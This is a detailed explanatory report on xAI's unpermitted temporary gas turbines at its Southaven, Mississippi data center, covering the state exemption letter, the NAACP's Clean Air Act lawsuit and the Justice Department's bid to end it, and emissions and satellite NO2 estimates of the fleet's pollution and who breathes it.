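On July 16, 2025, the day of the Memphis appeal, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former Duke power plant in Southaven. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, had told a meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1.

On July 25 Mayo emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality to say that xAI planned to install combustion turbines and believed it could do so without permits. Four days later the department replied in a letter that the turbines were exempt as long as each stayed attached to a portable unit, such as a flatbed trailer, and was on the site for less than 12 months.

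The first three turbines were on site by August 1. xAI's consultants kept the department informed by email as the plan grew from 16 turbines in mid-August to 18 in September. All 18 appear in an aerial photograph from October 31. Nine more had arrived by early January 2026, for a total of 27 turbines and about 495 MW. The consultants reported that the 13 MW units, just over half the fleet, had SCR and oxidation catalysts or would get them before they ran. The larger units had only water injection. No permit required any of these controls, so xAI could have switched them off without breaking a limit.

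The public learned of the turbines from their noise. The Mississippi Free Press reported that Jason Haley, a Southaven resident, was doing yard work when he heard what he took for a neighbor's forgotten leaf blower. When he came home from a trip a week later, the noise was still going. By November his neighbors were complaining too. In January reporters from Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and filmed turbines running, nearly two weeks after the EPA had confirmed that such machines need permits. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* noted that officials in Shelby County, like those in Mississippi, had taken the view that the turbines did not need permits, despite long-standing EPA policy.

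xAI did apply for a permit in Southaven, but for a different plant. On January 14, 2026 it asked to install 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 MW. Hundreds of people attended the only hearing, on February 17, and nobody spoke in favor. The state's permit board approved the plant three weeks later, on March 10. In an email exchange between EPA and state staff, which the NAACP quotes, one official mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized" and another phrase in the correspondence was "directive from my upper management".

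The permit allows the new plant to emit 423 tons of NOx a year. The NAACP estimates that the 27 temporary turbines, which have less than half the plant's capacity, could emit about 1,700 tons. Per megawatt, the permit allows the plant about a tenth of the temporary turbines' estimated emissions. The permit does not apply to the temporary turbines, which could keep running beside the new plant without an emissions limit.

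Mississippi decided on the permit application in eight weeks. Getting a permit first would have delayed xAI longer than that, because an application takes months to prepare and turbines with full SCR are harder to get than turbines without it. Still, the exemption saved xAI months, while a grid connection can take years.

On April 9 the NAACP and two local groups appealed the permit. They argued that the state had relied on faulty data and understated the pollution from the plant and neighboring facilities.

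### Reuters finds 59 turbines

In January xAI said it was running 27 temporary turbines. The NAACP's lawyers counted 33 by early May, and on July 14 Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported 59, none with a federal clean air permit. Reuters had obtained consultants' emails to the state through a public records request. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reports that at least 57 of the turbines were in Southaven and two were at a site Reuters could not identify.

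The emails included the manufacturers' emission figures for 32 of the turbines, 30 of them in Southaven. Reuters calculated that these 30 could emit close to 2,500 tons of NOx if they ran all year at 80% of capacity. Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said this would place the site among the 25 gas plants with the highest NOx emissions in the country.

The calculation leaves out about half of the fleet, so the true potential emissions were probably much higher. But a fleet that includes backup units will not run every machine all year, and Mailloux compared Southaven's potential emissions with other plants' actual emissions. The Next Web also gives the threshold for federal permitting as 100 tons a year, but that figure applies to operating permits. The NAACP's main claim concerns review before construction, for which the threshold is 250 tons. The fleet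 would exceed either threshold many times over.

Reuters then looked at who lives within five miles of the turbines. On the Mississippi side, about 46% of residents are Black, compared with 33% in DeSoto County as a whole. On the Tennessee side, about 94% are Black, compared with 52% in Shelby County. Of the 28 census tracts in this area, 27 have estimated asthma rates above the county average, and 24 have estimated rates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease above the county average.

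This is good evidence that the people near the plant are unusually vulnerable and unusually likely to be Black. It is weaker evidence about exposure, because a circle around the plant doesn't account for wind. It doesn't show that the turbines have made anyone ill, since the rates are estimates for whole tracts and asthma was common there long before August 2025.

Mississippi's regulator repeated to Reuters that portable or temporary turbines do not need an air permit. xAI did not respond.

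### The NAACP's case

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, in the federal court for northern Mississippi. They make three claims:

- The companies built and ran a stationary source without the permits that Mississippi's own air plan requires. The EPA has approved that plan, so federal courts can enforce it.
- The plant is a major source, and the companies built it without a major-source permit or the best available controls.
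- The plant could emit more than 10 tons of formaldehyde a year, which makes it a major source of hazardous pollutants under a separate part of the Act, and the companies have not met the limits and testing rules for such plants.

The plaintiffs want the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and proper controls. They also seek civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would go to the US Treasury and not to the neighbors.

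At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that opening a 400 MW data center six months early would bring in at least $2 billion in extra revenue. A judge could count several violations, but even five would cost about a tenth of that. So the order to stop is the part of the case that could change what a company in xAI's position decides.

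On May 6, the NAACP requested a preliminary injunction to shut down the turbines while the case continued. Judge Debra Brown scheduled a hearing on the evidence for August 24.

### xAI's defense

xAI's main argument is that the turbines are mobile sources. Mississippi's air plan exempts 15 categories of equipment from permits, among them recreational heaters and machines that prepare food for sale. By the NAACP's reading, none of the 15 covers equipment merely because it is temporary. But one does cover mobile sources, and xAI argued that it includes turbines on trailers, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The company added that a sudden loss of power would make its chatbot, Grok, largely stop working.

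The NAACP replied that these machines are mobile only in name. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the dispute. xAI had also laid concrete pads under them and installed transformers and permanent-looking gas lines, although the equipment must leave within a year. For the first three turbines, that year ended on August 1, 2026.

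xAI has a better point about fairness. It asked the responsible agency in advance, described what it wanted to do and got a written answer that it needed no permit. The state has stood by that answer ever since. Companies rely on such letters all the time, and few would think it reasonable for a court to fine them for it later. But the argument gets weaker with time. In January 2026 the EPA stated publicly that turbines on vehicles are stationary sources, and in February the NAACP sent its notice. The fleet more than doubled after that.

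The company also argued that the lawsuit was unconstitutional. Article II gives the president and the officials under him the power to enforce federal law. xAI argued that Congress therefore can't give part of that power to private groups, which voters did not elect and the president can't dismiss.

### The government tries to end the lawsuit

On June 15, 2026, the Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed (*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). According to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, this was the first time the US government had tried to end a private group's environmental suit against a private company in this way.

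The Clean Air Act lets the government join any such suit, and nobody disputed that. The department argued that a party who joins gets all the rights of an original plaintiff, including the right to drop the case before the defendant has answered the complaint. It also argued that the government's decision to drop the case should bind the NAACP, because the government is the main enforcer of the Act and the penalties go to its treasury. Otherwise, it said, private groups could overrule the executive branch about when to enforce federal law.

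The department also explained why it wanted the case to end. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, declared that Grok's continued operation is "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok is one of only three leading commercial models suitable for critical work on the military's secret networks, and that it helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Operation Epic Fury. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that a shutdown would immediately disrupt the state's economy.

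These are serious interests, but nobody has tested them in court. The declaration leaves open how much of the military's use depends on the Southaven turbines, and whether other data centers or the other two models could take over. The department told the judge that its reasons should not affect the outcome because, in its view, a court has no power to review them.

In August Brown told the lawyers at a conference that she intended to refuse the dismissal. The government appealed on September 18, before she issued a written decision, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. Brown later called the appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). xAI also asked the appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, for a pause, telling it that the military uses Grok for targeting. The Fifth Circuit refused the government's request to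 halt the case because Brown had not yet ruled.

Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the suit but not end it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that gives the government the power to end it, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). She reasoned that Congress had already required officials who want to block a private suit to bring their own case against the polluter and pursue it diligently. The EPA has brought no case against xAI. Brown also wrote that the national security argument was irrelevant to the question.

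Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP within the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States", according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. The claim largely repeats the department's earlier argument, so Brown is unlikely to accept it, but a formal ruling on it would give the government another route to the Fifth Circuit.

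### The ruling on mobile sources and what it leaves open

On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan and that the Act entitles the NAACP to sue. She also held that such private suits are constitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs aren't using the president's power because they sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

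The judge accepted that the state had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but held that the state's view does not bind a court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Her ruling removes the legal basis of the July 2025 letter in her court, but it does not bind courts elsewhere, and Mississippi has not withdrawn the letter.

Brown has not found that xAI broke the law. At this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if the facts they allege were true. The NAACP must still prove that the plant harms the group's members and how much the turbines can emit, which determines whether the plant is a major source. But without the mobile-source argument, xAI has few legal defenses left on the permits. The emissions would also have to be several times lower than every published estimate for the plant to fall under 250 tons.

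xAI's reliance on the letter could still matter when the judge sets a penalty. The Clean Air Act tells courts to consider a company's good faith, which would help xAI, and the money it saved by not complying, which would not.

Moltzen reported that the NAACP's request for an injunction was still pending on October 24, more than five months after it was filed. The delay affected people downwind as a denial would have, because xAI could keep running the turbines throughout the first six months of the lawsuit. The fleet nearly doubled in the first three months.

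### What residents said and what changed

Many people near the turbines have described their effects. A nurse who lives less than a mile from the Southaven plant told the NAACP's lawyers that she wears earplugs to sleep. A couple five and a half miles away, one of whom has been hospitalized with breathing trouble, said they invite relatives less often and have discussed leaving a house that has been in the family for more than 20 years. The Mississippi Free Press reported that Angie Davis spoke at the February hearing about her daughter and granddaughter, who live near the site. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that another woman, whose family has owned land across the street for generations, gave up her plan to retire there.

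The lawyers chose the people in the complaint because a plaintiff must show personal harm. People who go to hearings are usually those who object, so the unanimous opposition at both hearings does not measure opinion in either city. Residents can reliably describe the noise and how they have changed their habits. They can't tell whether the turbines caused a particular asthma attack, and few claimed to. Most said they feared what the exhaust would do.

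Protest achieved more in Memphis than in Southaven. xAI removed its unpermitted turbines from the Memphis site and accepted an emissions limit of 87 tons. In August 2025 the city council set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighborhoods closest to its facilities. This is one of the few cases in which people near such a plant have a formal claim on its benefits, but it doesn't cover Southaven, which is in Mississippi. That state approved the permanent plant over the objections of everyone who spoke, and the number of temporary turbines kept growing. Some Southaven residents have sued separately over the noise.

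Sarah Gladney, a 72-year-old Boxtown resident, told Reuters that she expected xAI to keep moving into other communities. After giving up its temporary turbines in Memphis, the company had already assembled a larger fleet less than ten miles away.

The case is so well documented because the opponents had lawyers, aircraft and the state's emails, and because Reuters and Floodlight investigated. A fleet in a less crowded place, or with quieter machines, might not have drawn this scrutiny, so the Memphis record can't show how often this happens. The case is also extreme, because the temporary fleet is one of the largest anywhere and the military uses the defendant's product. The record does show that a state agency let a company run a power plant of several hundred megawatts near homes and schools for more than a year without an air permit, and that the neighbors' legal remedies did not stop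 it in that time.

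## How much the turbines emit: permits, equipment lists and stack tests

Nobody has measured the Southaven fleet's annual NOx emissions. The permanent plant xAI is building at the same site must record its NOx continuously, but the temporary turbines have no instruments to do this, so every published figure for them is a calculation. These estimates range from 1,700 to more than 5,000 tons a year, mostly because they are based on different numbers of turbines and different assumptions about how hard the turbines run.

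### Estimating emissions from a list of machines

The usual method is to multiply five numbers for each turbine and add up the results:

NOx emitted = capacity × load × running hours × heat rate × emission factor

A turbine's load is the share of its capacity at which it runs. Its heat rate is the fuel it burns per megawatt-hour of electricity, and its emission factor is the NOx it makes per unit of fuel.

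Qiang and colleagues' satellite study also estimates the whole fleet's emissions from a list of its machines, without using the satellite data. The list comes from an agreed order, a settlement between Mississippi's environmental commission and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech. The July 2026 order, which the state amended in September, lists 68 delivered turbines and sets a date by which each must stop running. It bars new mobile turbines after July 15 but does not cap the fleet's emissions.

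The running hours come from a table for June 2026 that xAI's consultant sent the state. It records 21,439 hours across 59 turbines, or about half the month for the average turbine. The table gives no power output, so the researchers assumed each turbine ran at 80% load.

The estimate for ten Gen8 turbines, a version of the TM2500, illustrates the method. The turbines ran for a combined 4,260 hours in June. Each has a capacity of about 35.6 MW, so at 80% load they generated about 121,000 megawatt-hours. By the manufacturer's figures, they burn 8.35 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour and emit 0.094 pounds of NOx per MMBtu. That comes to about 95,000 pounds of NOx, or 43 metric tons, for the month.

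For April to July 2026, the same calculation gives 1,726 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 631 metric tons of NOx for the fleet.

| Turbines | Share of electricity | NOx per megawatt-hour | Share of NOx | Source of the emission factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130, with SCR | 22% | 0.04 kg | 2% | Permit for the permanent plant |
| TM2500 Gen4, Gen6 and Gen8, and FT8 | 54% | 0.36 to 0.40 kg | 53% | Manufacturers' figures |
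| TM2500 Gen2 and Gen7, M35 and JT35 | 25% | 0.66 kg | 45% | Generic EPA factor |

Together, the units without SCR made 78% of the electricity at an average of 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. The fleet average is therefore:

0.78 × 0.46 + 0.22 × 0.04 ≈ 0.37 kg per megawatt-hour

The 631 metric tons average out to 216 kg an hour over the 122 days. Dividing that by the fleet average (0.366 kg per MWh before rounding) gives an average output of about 590 MW, or 40% of the 1,473 MW average capacity on the site during those months. At the same hourly rate, a full year's emissions would be about 1,900 metric tons.

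The 1,900 tons is an annual rate, not the total for any actual year. The fleet was much smaller at first, and the researchers estimated that it emitted 19 to 120 kg an hour over the first eight months. Adding April to July brings the total for the first twelve months to roughly 740 to 1,330 metric tons.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The load is a guess, and the fleet would emit 162 kg an hour at 60% load but 269 kg at 100%. The operating hours are actual figures but cover only June, and the researchers assumed that each model ran for the same share of the time in other months. They also used a single emission factor for each model, even during start-ups, when SCR removes little NOx until the catalyst is hot.

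Another weak point is that 45% of the estimated NOx is calculated from a generic EPA factor, which dates from 2000 and works out to about 35 ppm. If the models in the last row of the table instead run at the 25 ppm that manufacturers usually guarantee, the fleet's estimated rate falls from 216 to about 189 kg an hour.

The manufacturers' heat rates could instead make the estimate too low. A turbine that burns 8.35 MMBtu per megawatt-hour is about 41% efficient, slightly better than the 39% that GE Vernova advertises for the TM2500. Two TM2500s tested in California burned an average of 10.2 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. Using that number for every TM2500 in the fleet raises the total to 233 kg an hour.

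### Checks against stack tests and gas deliveries

In a stack test, technicians put a probe into the exhaust and measure the pollutants while the turbine runs steadily. Qiang and colleagues compared the emission rates in their inventory with stack tests at two other sites. Tests in 2021 at the Greenleaf 1 plant in Yuba City, California, found 0.36 and 0.38 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour for the two water-injected TM2500s. The inventory lists 0.36 kg for the TM2500 versions that have manufacturers' figures. Seven turbines with SCR at a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, emitted about 0.02 kg per megawatt-hour, half the inventory's rate for such units. Correcting that rate would barely change the fleet's total, since the units with SCR emit only 2% of the NOx.

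The tests are good evidence of how clean these models can be, but weaker evidence of their daily operation in Southaven, because a test lasts a few hours and the operator knows it is coming. Mississippi's order requires performance tests on the 14 units with SCR, but the results will provide little information about the machines that produce the other 98% of emissions.

For the second check, the researchers used the amount of gas scheduled for delivery to the site each day, as posted by Texas Gas Transmission, which owns the pipeline serving it. This measure of how much the turbines run doesn't depend on the consultant's table or the assumed load. The researchers converted the deliveries from July 13 to September 30 into NOx emissions, using the Greenleaf results for units without SCR and a 2 ppm rate for the rest. They got 181 to 309 kg an hour, depending on the month and the turbine efficiency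 they assumed.

Scheduled gas is what a customer books, which can differ from what it burns. The calculation also applies the Greenleaf results to all the turbines without SCR, so it can't test whether the generic EPA factor suits the other models. Still, the two checks make it unlikely that the true rate is half or double the estimate.

### Comparison with the grid and the permanent plant

When customers in the region use one more megawatt-hour of grid electricity, power plants emit about 0.18 kg more NOx. Qiang and colleagues took this marginal rate from AVERT, an EPA tool that predicts which plants change their output when demand changes. The Southaven fleet emits about twice as much per megawatt-hour, and its units without SCR emit about two and a half times as much. Its units with SCR emit less than a quarter as much as the grid, so on-site gas power does not have to add more NOx than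 grid power would.

AVERT is designed for small changes, and the researchers used it for changes of 1 and 10 MW. A data center that draws 590 MW might need new power plants, and a new combined-cycle plant with SCR would emit far less than 0.18 kg. The comparison covers only NOx. Coal plants supply about 28% of the marginal power and emit much more sulfur dioxide than gas turbines, so the gap in health damage is narrower than the gap in NOx.

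The permanent plant's permit requires it to emit less NOx per unit of electricity than the grid does. It limits the turbines to 2 ppm of NOx, and all 41 together to 401 US tons (364 metric tons) a year. At its full output of about 1,240 MW, the plant could make twice as much electricity as the temporary fleet did on average, while emitting about a fifth as much NOx. If the temporary turbines had met the 2 ppm limit from April to July, they would have emitted 56 metric tons of NOx instead of 631.

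The temporary fleet could emit more per megawatt-hour in January 2027 because the state's order ends the authorization of all 14 units with SCR on December 31, while most of the others may stay until dates between March and July. The researchers calculated that the authorized units' capacity-weighted average emission rate would rise from 0.38 to 0.44 kg per megawatt-hour.

### Why the published totals differ

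The plaintiffs' emissions figures rose as xAI added turbines. The complaint gave a total of more than 1,700 tons a year for 27 turbines. When the NAACP asked for an injunction in May, Earthjustice gave 2,508 tons for 33 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) then estimated more than 4,000 tons for 46 turbines, the Memphis Flyer reported. By June 11 the plaintiffs counted at least 57 turbines, according to *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). The highest figure, over 5,000 tons, appears in *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, which Tom's Hardware published in November.

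| Estimate | Turbines counted | Assumed running | NOx per year (US tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP complaint, April | 27 | Potential to emit | Over 1,700 |
| Injunction request, May | 33 | Potential to emit | 2,508 |
| SELC, May | 46 | Potential to emit | Over 4,000 |
| Reuters, July | 30 of 59 | All year at 80% load | About 2,500 |
| Allegation reported in November | Probably 57 or more | Potential to emit | Over 5,000 |
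| Qiang and colleagues | 54 on average | June's recorded hours at 80% load | About 2,100 |

The last figure is the 1,900 metric tons converted to US tons, which are about 10% lighter. That difference is small compared with the others.

Most of the growth in the plaintiffs' figures comes from the added turbines. But tonnage more than doubled while the fleet grew by 70%, because nearly all the units with SCR were on site by early January and most later arrivals lacked it.

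The gap between the plaintiffs' latest figure and the study's comes mainly from running time, because potential to emit assumes nonstop running at full output. The study's own rates can be used the same way. From April to July the site had an average of 1,249 MW without SCR and 224 MW with it, and at full output for 8,760 hours:

- the units without SCR would emit 1,249 × 8,760 × 0.46 ≈ 5,030,000 kg;
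- the units with SCR would emit 224 × 8,760 × 0.04 ≈ 80,000 kg.

The total is about 5,100 metric tons, or 5,600 US tons, close to what the plaintiffs allege. The two calculations may share some manufacturers' data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But it shows that "over 5,000 tons" and "about 2,100 tons" can both be right. The larger number is relevant to whether the plant needed a major-source permit, and the smaller one is a better guide to what people downwind have breathed.

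Reuters' 2,500 tons is close to the study's total only by coincidence, since it covers half the fleet running nonstop.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* (2026) reported an NAACP allegation that the turbines had increased NOx exhaust by 111%, fine particles by 83% and formaldehyde by 88%. These percentages probably describe how much the plaintiffs' estimate grew as the fleet did, not a doubling of pollution in the area. Applying them to the May figures for 33 turbines gives about 5,300 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which match the allegation reported in November.

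In January 2026 Mississippi's environmental commission approved a plan for keeping DeSoto County within the ozone standard, with emission projections through 2036. Qiang and colleagues found that the draft plan and its workbooks leave out the turbine fleet.

### Formaldehyde and fine particles

The estimates for other pollutants are much less reliable. For the first 27 turbines, SELC's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026) gives potential emissions of up to 19 tons of formaldehyde, 180 tons of fine particles and 500 tons of carbon monoxide a year. Earthjustice's figures for 33 turbines are 25 tons of formaldehyde, 236 tons of fine particles and 837 tons of carbon monoxide. Reuters calculated 22 tons of formaldehyde for 30 turbines.

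The formaldehyde figures agree well, but none is based on measurements from the Southaven stacks. The carbon monoxide figures differ widely. The Next Web reports that Reuters calculated 4,000 tons for 30 turbines, almost five times Earthjustice's figure for 33. Both pollutants come from incomplete burning, so this disagreement is a reason for caution about the formaldehyde figures too. Manufacturers' figures for steady running may also be too low for turbines that often start up or run at low output.

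This uncertainty matters for the NAACP's claim that the plant exceeds the 10-ton threshold for formaldehyde. If the plaintiffs' estimate for the original 27 turbines is twice the true value, those turbines emit less than the threshold. The alleged 47 tons from the larger fleet would have to be nearly five times the true value for that fleet to fall below it.

The particles that gas turbines emit directly are hard to measure because their concentration in the exhaust is so low. Qiang and colleagues had no particle tests from the fleet, so they used generic EPA factors and, as an alternative, factors from permits for similar turbines. They counted direct particles only when comparing the fleet with the grid, not in their main estimate of deaths. In the plaintiffs' figures, direct particles weigh about a tenth as much as the NOx, but they can do more harm per ton because only part of the NOx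 turns into particles. Adding direct particles and sulfur dioxide raised the fleet's modeled health damage per megawatt-hour by between half and two-thirds.

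## What satellites and air monitors detected around the turbines

An emissions estimate shows how much NOx leaves the stacks, but not how the air nearby changed or who breathes it. There is no official NO2 monitor near the Southaven turbines, so the best evidence comes from satellites. Qiang and colleagues have done the most thorough analysis of the satellite data.

### Measuring the change from orbit

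The researchers' main instrument is TEMPO, which NASA operates from an orbit that keeps it above North America. Every daylight hour it scans the continent and records the sunlight reflected back to space. NO2 absorbs certain wavelengths, so the amount of light missing at those wavelengths shows how much NO2 the light passed through. Researchers report the result as a column, meaning all the NO2 above a given patch of ground. All column figures below are in the usual unit, 10^15 molecules per square centimetre.

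NO2 over a city rises and falls with traffic, season and wind, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a run of calm days for a new source. The researchers guarded against this by comparing places and years at once. For each scan they took the average column within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the average over a reference area 10 to 20 km away. They weighted 201 grid cells in that ring so that together they resembled the surroundings of the turbines in roads, traffic, paved land, vegetation and earlier NO2. They left out cells near a refinery, the Allen power station and Colossus 1. Then they matched each 2026 scan with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. If E is the average excess near the turbines in a given year:

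rise = E(2026) − ½ × [E(2024) + E(2025)]

Suppose the column was 2.3 near the turbines and 2.1 in the reference area in both earlier years, then 3.5 and 2.2 in 2026. The excess near the turbines grew from 0.2 to 1.3, a rise of 1.1. Subtracting the reference area removes its 0.1 increase, which might come from weather or traffic across the region.

The actual rise from April to July 2026 was 1.10 (95% interval 0.58 to 1.66), about 49% of the average NO2 column near the site in the two earlier years. This estimate comes from 310 matched scans, all taken between noon and 4 p.m. In August and September the rise was 2.69 (2.20 to 3.22). The spring excess did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, before any turbines arrived. The 2026 figures are probably too low, because TEMPO's software assumes a vertical distribution of NO2 that leaves out the new source.

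The researchers ran the analysis with 300 combinations of choices, such as how far away to put the reference area and how closely to match the hours, and every one showed a rise. Measurements from TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument that passes over once a day and uses different software, also showed a rise. In those measurements, the spring excess at the site stayed between 0.05 and 0.21 from 2019 to 2025, then rose by 0.79 in 2026.

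### How unusual the rise was

TROPOMI's longer record let the researchers compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations, which they chose without looking at 2026 changes. They scored each location by how far its 2026 excess was from its 2020–2025 average, divided by the sum of its usual year-to-year variation and the uncertainty in the 2026 figure. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. When they scored every year from 2020 to 2025 the same way, the highest score anywhere was 2.68, near Green Bay, Wisconsin, in 2021. The typical location hardly changed in 2026, so neither nationwide weather nor a software update can explain Southaven's rise.

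The researchers also searched the contiguous United States for lasting local increases without specifying any sites in advance. For April to July, Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of the search that produced a usable ranking. Whenever it ranked second, a wildfire in Colorado ranked first.

These rankings measure change, so a high rank does not necessarily mean a place has the dirtiest air. When the researchers instead ranked places by how far NO2 exceeded the local background in spring 2026, Southaven came ninth. The other places near the top were long-standing industrial centers.

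### Tying the rise to the turbines

The rise grew as turbines were added. It stayed small through March 2026, while the site had less than 700 MW, and became statistically detectable in May. Over the 14 months after the first turbines arrived, each additional 100 MW without SCR was associated with an increase of 0.16 in the column (0.05 to 0.26). This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because there are only 14 monthly points and anything else that grew over the same period would show a similar pattern. Dropping August and September 2026 halves the estimated increase to 0.08.

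The NO2 pattern was also consistent with a local source. Levels fell with distance from the turbines and rose when the air was nearly still. Scans with winds below 3 metres per second made up 37% of the spring sample but accounted for about three-quarters of the rise. In earlier years, the excess near the site was unrelated to wind speed.

The strongest test uses wind direction. The researchers rotated every scan so that the wind always blew the same way, then compared the 15 km downwind of the turbines with the 15 km upwind. Ordinary city pollution could have skewed this comparison if winds had shifted between years, so they repeated it three times, each time applying one year's wind directions to all three years of scans. With the 2026 winds, the downwind side gained 1.51. With the 2024 and 2025 winds, it gained 0.06 and 0.25, neither significant. The added NO2 was therefore downwind of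 the site in 2026, a pattern that heavier traffic or a change in the satellite's software would not produce.

The wind test cannot separate the turbines from another source nearby. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, has a gas plant 1.5 km away, which is less than the width of one TEMPO pixel. But that plant measures its exhaust hourly, and its emissions from April to June were only about 16% higher than in the previous two years. The researchers calculated that the plant's emissions would have to be about 65 times as high as reported to cause the whole rise. Construction is also an unlikely cause. The researchers found no increase at the site in mid-2025, when builders were already at work but no turbines had arrived, and none at a large data center campus under construction in Louisiana. Together with the wind test, these checks make a source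 other than the turbines very unlikely.

### A second study with a much higher emission rate

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) independently analyzed data from the same satellite in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They found that the average column within 10 km of the turbines was 50% higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The two studies agree on the change in the air but differ on how much NOx caused it.

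Gauld and colleagues averaged the scans over two weeks at a time, rotated them to a common wind direction and subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. They added up the NO2 across the plume and multiplied it by the wind speed to get the amount passing each hour. The method gave only a little over half of the true emissions at seven US power plants that measure their own exhaust, so they multiplied their Southaven result by 1.78. They estimated that the turbines emitted 870 kg of NOx an hour, give or take 165, from March to mid-August 2026. That is about four times the 216 kg an hour in the inventory by Qiang and colleagues, which covers April to July.

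The higher figure, 870 kg an hour, is hard to reconcile with what the turbines were likely to emit. If every turbine had run continuously at full power, at the inventory's average emission rates, the fleet would have emitted about 580 kg of NOx an hour. Scheduled gas deliveries suggest that the turbines ran much less. To reach 870 kg, they would have had to emit several times as much NOx per unit of fuel as stack tests of similar machines found. That could happen if the water injection works badly, and nobody has published stack tests of the Southaven units without SCR.

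The satellite estimate could also be too high. Its correction factor comes from remote power plants, while the Southaven plume lies over a city with other sources of pollution. Dropping the correction would lower the estimate to 489 kg, still more than twice the inventory figure. For now the inventory is the safer figure because stack tests and gas deliveries both support it. But those checks are indirect, and if the satellite estimate is right, health estimates based on the inventory are too low in the same proportion.

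The late-summer data add to the doubt. The rise in the column more than doubled between spring and late summer, while the capacity without SCR grew by only 20%. Qiang and colleagues attribute about a third of the difference to weaker winds. Gauld and colleagues also found that emissions peaked in August, at about 1,250 kg an hour. The turbines may have run harder in the heat, or summer air chemistry and wildfire smoke may have affected the readings. Leaving out smoky scans lowers the late-summer rise from 2.69 to 2.10.

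### Who lives in the hotspot

Qiang and colleagues defined the hotspot as the area where the column rose from April to September by at least 0.5, about a fifth of the spring level near the site before the turbines. They spread 2020 census counts across individual buildings and estimated that the hotspot had about 116,100 residents (95% interval 103,000 to 137,800), including 30,100 children and 18,000 people aged 65 or over. About two-thirds live in Tennessee (interval 52 to 76%).

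| Area | Residents | Share in Tennessee | Black | Below poverty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of at least 0.25 | 156,100 | 64% | 74% | 27% |
| Rise of at least 0.5 (the hotspot) | 116,100 | 66% | 76% | 27% |
| Rise of at least 1.0 | 81,400 | 64% | 77% | 27% |
| Hotspot, Tennessee side | 76,000 | | 93% | 31% |
| Hotspot, Mississippi side | 40,100 | | 45% | 19% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | | | 52% | 18% |
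| DeSoto County, Mississippi | | | 33% | 10% |

The number of people affected depends heavily on the threshold, which is an analytical choice, not a health limit. Doubling it lowers the estimate of 116,100 people by about 35,000, and halving it raises the estimate by 40,000. At every threshold, about three-quarters of the hotspot's residents are Black, more than a quarter are poor and nearly two-thirds live in Tennessee. The total is therefore rough, but the finding that the plume falls mainly on poor, Black neighborhoods is solid.

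Although the satellite hotspot follows the plume, on each side of the state line it has almost the same share of Black residents as Reuters' five-mile circle.

Neighborhoods with more Black residents saw larger rises in NO2, but this link disappears once the researchers account for each neighborhood's distance and direction from the turbines. Black neighborhoods got no more pollution than others in the same position relative to the plant. The disparity remains, and it comes from where the plant stands and which way the wind blows. The satellite data cannot show why xAI chose the site.

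### What people breathe at street level

To convert a column into the concentration people breathe, a researcher must know how the gas is spread vertically, which changes by the hour.

During the spring scans, the layer of air that mixes down to the ground averaged about 1,300 metres deep. If the added NO2 had spread evenly through that layer, the rise of 1.10 would equal about 0.3 parts per billion at the ground, and the late-summer rise would equal about 0.7. The federal limits are 53 parts per billion averaged over a year and 100 over one hour. By this rough estimate, the average afternoon increase within 5 km is a tiny fraction of either limit.

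The true exposure could be much higher at some times and places. An average over a 5 km circle and many afternoons doesn't show the hours when the plume comes down on a particular street. TEMPO also takes no measurements at night, when most people are at home and the layer of air that the gas mixes into can be a tenth as deep, which makes the same amount of gas ten times as concentrated. But hot exhaust rises, and the researchers calculated that most of it ends up roughly 300 metres above the ground. At night it may pass over the nearest homes and reach the ground farther away.

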